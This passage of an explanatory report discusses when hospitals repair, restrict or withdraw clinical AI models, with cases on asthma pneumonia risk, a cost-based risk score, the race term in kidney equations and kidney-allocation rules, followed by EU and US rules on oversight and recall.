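The hospital should restrict the network to patients without asthma at once, provided its asthma records are reliable. This keeps the network's benefit without harming patients with asthma. A repair that also removed the effect of inhaler prescriptions could later allow the hospital to use the network for patients with asthma too. Looking only at totals might lead a hospital to keep the unrepaired network for everyone, because it prevents more complications than it causes overall. The total also varies by site, and at a hospital where 15% of pneumonia patients had asthma, the unrepaired network would cause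 more complications than it prevented.

So far the calculation assumes that the network has no other faults. If an audit finds *k* faults and detects a share *d* of those that exist, the expected number it missed is roughly

*k*(1 − *d*)/*d*

Suppose tests with planted flaws show that the audit finds only 40% of faults the size of the asthma effect. Finding one fault then suggests that about 1.5 others remain. If each causes nine complications a year, together they cause 13.5, more than the 12 that the restricted network prevents, and the hospital should withdraw the network. At a detection rate of 90%, missed faults are expected to cause one complication a year, and restriction remains the better choice. The two options are equally good at a detection rate of about 43%.

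It is hard to estimate from one fault how many others exist, and any faults the audit missed may be smaller than the one it found. Still, the calculation shows why it was reasonable for the Pittsburgh team to reject its neural network but keep a readable logistic regression with the same asthma fault.

### Changing what the model predicts

One of the best-known repairs of a clinical model changed the outcome it predicted but not its features. US health systems used a commercial risk score to choose patients for programs that give extra help to people with complex illnesses. In a 2019 *Science* paper, Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at one academic hospital. At the score cutoff for automatic enrollment, Black patients had 26% more chronic conditions than white patients.

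The model predicted the cost of each patient's care, which its users treated as a measure of need. But care for Black patients cost about $1,800 less per year than care for equally ill white patients, partly because Black patients had less access to it. The model predicted costs accurately for both groups, and race was not among its features.

Diagnoses, medicines and earlier costs are all reasonable predictors of future cost, so a clinician who looked only at a ranking of features would probably have approved the model. The team needed to test a different expectation, for example that patients with the same score should be about equally ill whatever their race.

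The company that made the model confirmed the problem in its own data on about 3.7 million patients. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than white patients with the same scores. Obermeyer and colleagues worked with the company to develop a new target that combined health with cost, which reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758. This is good evidence that the repair worked, although a model trained partly to predict health should do better on a measure of health. A hospital would also have to look at who received help and what happened to them to find out whether patients benefited.

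The same kind of mistake occurs outside hospitals. *Open Veins of AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell and Magaard, 2026) describes an unpublished audit of a Latin American model that scored 3.9 million children for welfare risk but in practice detected poverty. The paper also reports biased patterns that continued after developers removed protected attributes, such as demographic data, from the training data. A team therefore cannot verify a repair just by confirming that the feature is gone.

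### Taking race out of the kidney equation

The equation laboratories use to estimate kidney function is a clearer example of a model repaired because of one of its features. It estimates the glomerular filtration rate (GFR), the volume of blood the kidneys filter per minute, from a patient's creatinine, age and sex. The widely used 2009 version also multiplied the result by 1.159 if the patient was Black. Anyone could see in the formula that the equation used race, so the dispute was over whether it should.

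The race term could delay care by making a Black patient's kidneys appear healthier. In the United States, adults can start collecting waiting time for a transplant once their GFR falls to 20. For a 50-year-old Black man with a creatinine of 3.6 mg/dL, the 2009 equation gives 21.5, just above the limit. Without the race term, it gives 18.6.

In 2021, a task force of the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology recommended a new equation without race. Lesley Inker and colleagues had refitted it to patient data instead of simply deleting the term, and had compared the versions with directly measured GFR. The median errors were as follows, where a positive number means that the equation overestimated kidney function:

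| Equation | Black patients | Other patients |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 version with race | +3.7 | +0.5 |
| 2009 version with the race term dropped | −7.1 | +0.5 |
| 2021 version, refitted without race | −3.6 | +3.9 |

Dropping the race term made the estimate for Black patients less accurate. Refitting the equation brought their error back to about its earlier size but in the opposite direction, and made the estimate for other patients worse. The task force accepted this because it required that race not affect the result, not because of a belief about kidneys. It also encouraged wider use of cystatin C, another substance in the blood, because combining it with creatinine gives a more accurate estimate.

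The new equation gives 19.7 for the man in the example, so he would qualify. But correcting future estimates did not restore the waiting time patients had already lost, so from January 2023 the US transplant network required hospitals to adjust the waiting times of Black candidates whom the old equation had delayed. A hospital that repairs a model should likewise check whether earlier predictions still affect any patients.

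### Withdrawing a model one rule at a time

If a model consists of readable rules, a team can withdraw some of them and keep the rest. Pollack, Daillak and colleagues (2026), in *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?*, tried this with kidneys from deceased donors. Nearly 30% of the kidneys recovered in the United States in 2023 were never transplanted. Organizations normally offer each kidney to patients in order of priority, but they may skip part of the list if they expect the kidney to deteriorate before anyone accepts it. Skipping can save a kidney, but it passes over the patients who were next in line.

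The researchers trained models to predict whether someone would accept a kidney within the first 100 offers. Let *p* be the probability of this. Keeping a hard-to-place kidney on the normal list has a cost of 1, and unnecessarily skipping the list has a cost of β. The expected costs are therefore 1 − *p* for following the list and β*p* for skipping it, so it is better to follow the list when

*p* ≥ 1/(1 + β)

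Pollack and colleagues set β to 0.5, which gives a threshold of two thirds. A rule could recommend an action only if its entire 99% confidence interval for *p* lay on one side of that threshold. Rules from a decision tree and a random forest together gave recommendations for 20,181 of the 21,574 test kidneys (93.5%). The rest would go to a human expert, although the researchers used a more complex model as a stand-in.

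These recommendations came from 113 rules, so reviewers could assess the rules instead of 21,574 individual kidneys. Each rule had three possible outcomes:

| Outcome | Meaning | Rules |
|---|---|---|
| Kept | The rule may continue to recommend its action | 62 |
| Referred | A physician decides on each kidney it covers | 43 |
| Reversed | The reviewers propose the opposite action | 8 |

If a hospital applied these verdicts, 17,471 of the 20,181 kidneys would remain eligible for automation and the other 2,710 would go back to people. This would be a partial withdrawal, covering about 13% of the automated decisions.

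The review is weak evidence about the rules. It was done by a language model agent based on GPT-6, and Pollack and colleagues call it exploratory. They asked the agent to find 10 to 20 papers, encouraged it to keep or reverse rules freely, and let it develop its own criteria. It wrote individual reasons for the eight reversals and several referrals, then assigned the other verdicts by broad type of rule. The agent therefore did not carefully review each of the 62 kept rules, and no clinician validated the results.

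Six of the eight reversals concern kidneys with high creatinine, a possible sign of temporary injury. The researchers had told the agent to prioritize such rules, so it is unsurprising that it found them. The agent cited studies in which injured kidneys often worked well after transplantation. But the rules predict whether surgeons will accept a kidney, not whether it will work. For one of the reversed rules, the confidence interval for acceptance within 100 offers ran from 16% to 53%. If surgeons continue to refuse these kidneys, following the normal list could waste more of them. The studies may be a better reason to change surgeons' habits than to reverse the rules.

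The study's results also suggest a simpler restriction, acting on the rules only when both sets agree. When both sets agreed on a test kidney, they were right about 85% of the time. When only one set gave a recommendation, it was right about 57% or 61% of the time, depending on the set. The restriction would reduce the share of kidneys settled by rules from 93.5% to 79.4%, but it would also lower the average penalty for errors from 0.143 to 0.135, because the more complex model did better on the kidneys passed to it.

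Reviewing rules is much faster than reviewing cases, but it works only if the model is made up of parts that people can read. Even readable rules can be misleading. For example, Pollack and colleagues mention a rule about donors under 65 cm tall, but the medically relevant fact may be that the donor was under two years old.

### Why health systems retired tools in 2025

Hospitals that stop using AI tools often do so for ordinary business reasons. For *The AI tools that health systems retired in '25*, Becker's Hospital Review asked health system executives what they had dropped. FMOL Health in Louisiana canceled a billing tool before launch because installing it was far more complex than the vendor had suggested. City of Hope in California stopped using a commercial tool for improving clinical documentation because of security and privacy concerns. Mahaska Health in Iowa abandoned small pilots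 of tools that had not proved their value in clinical work or that its main software supplier was likely to duplicate.

Baptist Health South Florida had a more clinical reason for dropping a virtual assistant meant to direct patients to the right level of care. Fewer than 100 patients a month used it, and nine times out of ten it recommended urgent or emergency care to people who had a better option. The health system could see this from the tool's overall results without knowing which features caused it.

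None of the executives mentioned feature reliance, but their accounts show that a hospital can withdraw a tool without first explaining why it fails. The accounts are few and voluntary, so they do not show how often hospitals find faults in feature reliance. John Muir Health in California kept some disappointing pilots because the vendors were still improving them. That is reasonable for a tool that wastes time, but riskier for one that may endanger patients.

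### The case against withdrawal

Withdrawing a model also has consequences for patients. A hospital that switches off a faulty sepsis model returns to whatever it did before, which may have been worse. Doctors also have shortcuts and biases, and these can't be inspected directly as a model's weights can. In the kidney study, keeping the present system means continuing to discard kidneys that someone might have used. Pollack and colleagues estimate that their rules would have flagged for faster placement about 3,700 of the 8,418 kidneys that went unused in 2023, though they cannot say how many of those would have been transplanted.

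A flawed feature can also improve predictions. The old kidney equation was more accurate for Black patients with its race term than without it, and the hour of a blood test provides information about how concerned the doctor was. A team that removes every suspicious feature may make the model less accurate for everyone.

These are good reasons to compare a model with the care that would replace it, as the inequality above requires. That replacement can be unaided judgment, but it can also be a simpler model, an older score or the same model restricted to fewer patients. The Pittsburgh team lost little accuracy by choosing logistic regression, and the nephrologists replaced their equation rather than abandoning estimates.

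The model also has to help in practice. At Michigan, for example, the first version of the Epic Sepsis Model did not help until clinicians had already begun to act. If nobody has measured the benefit, fear of losing it is a weak reason to accept a known danger. A hospital can suspend such a model while it collects the missing evidence, since a suspension is easier to undo than an injury to a patient.

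### European and American rules in December 2026

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight and corrective action for high-risk systems, but these duties do not apply yet. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, lawmakers postponed them partly because technical standards were late. The high-risk rules apply from December 2, 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, including emergency patient triage, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in regulated products, including medical devices. The law firm Taylor Wessing says the 2026 amendment settled a long dispute by keeping AI medical devices within the high-risk rules. The industry association MedTech Europe notes that these devices must also comply with existing medical device law.

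Article 14 of the AI Act, as quoted by the law firm activeMind.legal, requires that the people overseeing a system be able to interpret its output, override it and stop the system, and that they remain aware of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the Act divides responsibility for this bias unevenly between the companies that provide systems and the organizations that use them. Being aware of the bias does not necessarily prevent it, and being able to stop a system helps only if the people overseeing it know there is a reason to stop it.

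According to the European Commission's *Article 20* page, providers who suspect that a system breaks the Act must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, depending on the problem. These options broadly match the outcomes of a feature check, but a failed clinical expectation triggers the duty only if it leads the provider to suspect noncompliance.

The United States exempts some decision support software from regulation as a medical device. Among other conditions, the software must not analyze medical images, and health professionals must be able to independently review the basis for its recommendations. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains these conditions in guidance revised in January 2026. The exemption therefore relies on clinicians' ability to judge individual recommendations, a safeguard that worked poorly in several of the trials.

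If software does count as a device, the FDA can oversee its recall. A recall can mean correcting a product as well as removing it, so a software update may qualify. Companies start most recalls themselves and must report corrections or removals that they make to reduce a risk to health. The FDA can order a recall if there is a reasonable probability of serious harm or death. The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI*, an opinion article, argues that this system was never designed to track how the performance of AI products changes after launch. It adds that many tools, including models that hospitals build for themselves, often fall outside the FDA's authority.

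Another set of US rules is about to end. Since January 2025, certified health record software that supplies a predictive tool has had to show users 31 facts about it, such as its intended use, training data and performance. Developers have also had to manage the tool's risks. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) has removed both requirements in a final rule known as HTI-5. *Department of Health and Human Services*, a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), gives October 28, 2026 as the rule's publication date and December 28 as its effective date.

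ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), the text of the rule, presents the changes as a way to reduce the burden on developers and promote innovation. Nonalgorithmic's commentary, *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), reports the agency's finding that clinicians rarely opened the software descriptions during care, but argues that the main readers were the hospital teams that buy and oversee software. Both claims can be true, and these teams will now have to obtain the information through their contracts. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) adds that certification will no longer include audits of how developers monitor changes in a model's performance.

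None of these rules explicitly requires anyone to measure a model's feature reliance and compare it with clinical expectations. A few provisions come close:

- As adopted in 2024, the EU Act's Annex IV requires providers of high-risk systems to document "the relevance of the different parameters", but it does not ask them to test whether that relevance makes clinical sense.
- The outgoing US requirements made developers disclose whether a tool used certain features, such as race, as inputs. They did not have to show how strongly its predictions depended on them.
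- A US nondiscrimination rule requires health care organizations that receive federal funds to make reasonable efforts to identify decision support tools that use race, sex, age or disability as inputs, and to reduce the risk of discrimination. A search for such inputs would have missed the cost-based risk score, which did not use race.

A hospital could also use its purchase contract to require the vendor to allow tests with altered records, report the results of its own feature checks and announce every new version. The vendor would not have to reveal the model's weights, as the experiments with planted flaws showed.

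### Who can switch a model off

An individual clinician can usually ignore a prediction but cannot remove the model from the hospital's software. In the EU, Article 26 of the AI Act as adopted in 2024 requires organizations that use a high-risk system to suspend its use and inform the provider if they have reason to think it presents a risk. Like the duties on oversight, this requirement does not apply yet. In the United States, the hospital or the vendor usually decides whether to remove a model.

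*Operationalizing AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Biomarkers* recommends that each model have a named clinical owner and a committee that includes clinicians, data scientists, and safety and legal experts. Before launch, the committee should approve the intended use, eligible patients, prohibited uses and measurements that staff will monitor. The hospital remains responsible for local oversight even if the vendor supplies documents and updates. A new device, changed data source or new software version should lead to a fresh assessment.

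For a feature check to have any effect, the committee must also decide in advance who may suspend the model and what result would trigger a suspension. In the invented pneumonia example, it could let the clinical owner exclude patients with asthma the same day, but require a full committee vote to include them again. Without such a rule, a team that has just spent a year installing a model may find reasons to call any failure minor.

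The American Medical Association similarly wants separate duties for physicians, developers and health care organizations, according to a brief that Vaidya (2026) reports on in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*. The association argues that physicians should not have to be the safeguard against patient harm from AI when they do not control much of its development and deployment. A physician who never sees how a model treats the whole population cannot reasonably be held responsible for finding a fault that is visible only at that level.

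### What happens after launch

*Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, a review of earlier reviews, concludes that oversight after launch exists but is incompletely specified and unevenly practiced, with little mature evidence from routine care. Yesil (2026), in *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight*, summarizes another review in which none of 12 studies reported a formal way for clinicians to keep overseeing a model after launch. The title overstates this finding, because a hospital may oversee a model without describing that oversight in a research article. But if the 12 studies are typical, other hospitals have few published examples to copy.

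The record of decisions that reviewers overturn is one useful source of evidence. Medicare, the US health insurance program mainly for older people, is running a pilot in six states in which AI helps decide whether to approve treatments in advance. According to Nonalgorithmic, the AI in Texas approved 62% of requests, and the figure rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed them. The clinicians therefore approved 58% of the requests that the AI had not approved. This tool is used for payment decisions rather than diagnosis, and its reviewers may have had better evidence than a doctor looking at a risk score.

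Each reversal corrected one decision, but only the total showed how often the AI had withheld approval from requests that clinicians considered justified. A hospital can likewise track how often reviewers overturn a clinical model's predictions and break the results down by feature. If reviewers overturn 5% of low-risk predictions overall but 30% of those for patients with asthma, the committee has a reason to repeat the feature check. A low rate is less informative because reviewers who trust the model too much will seldom overrule it.
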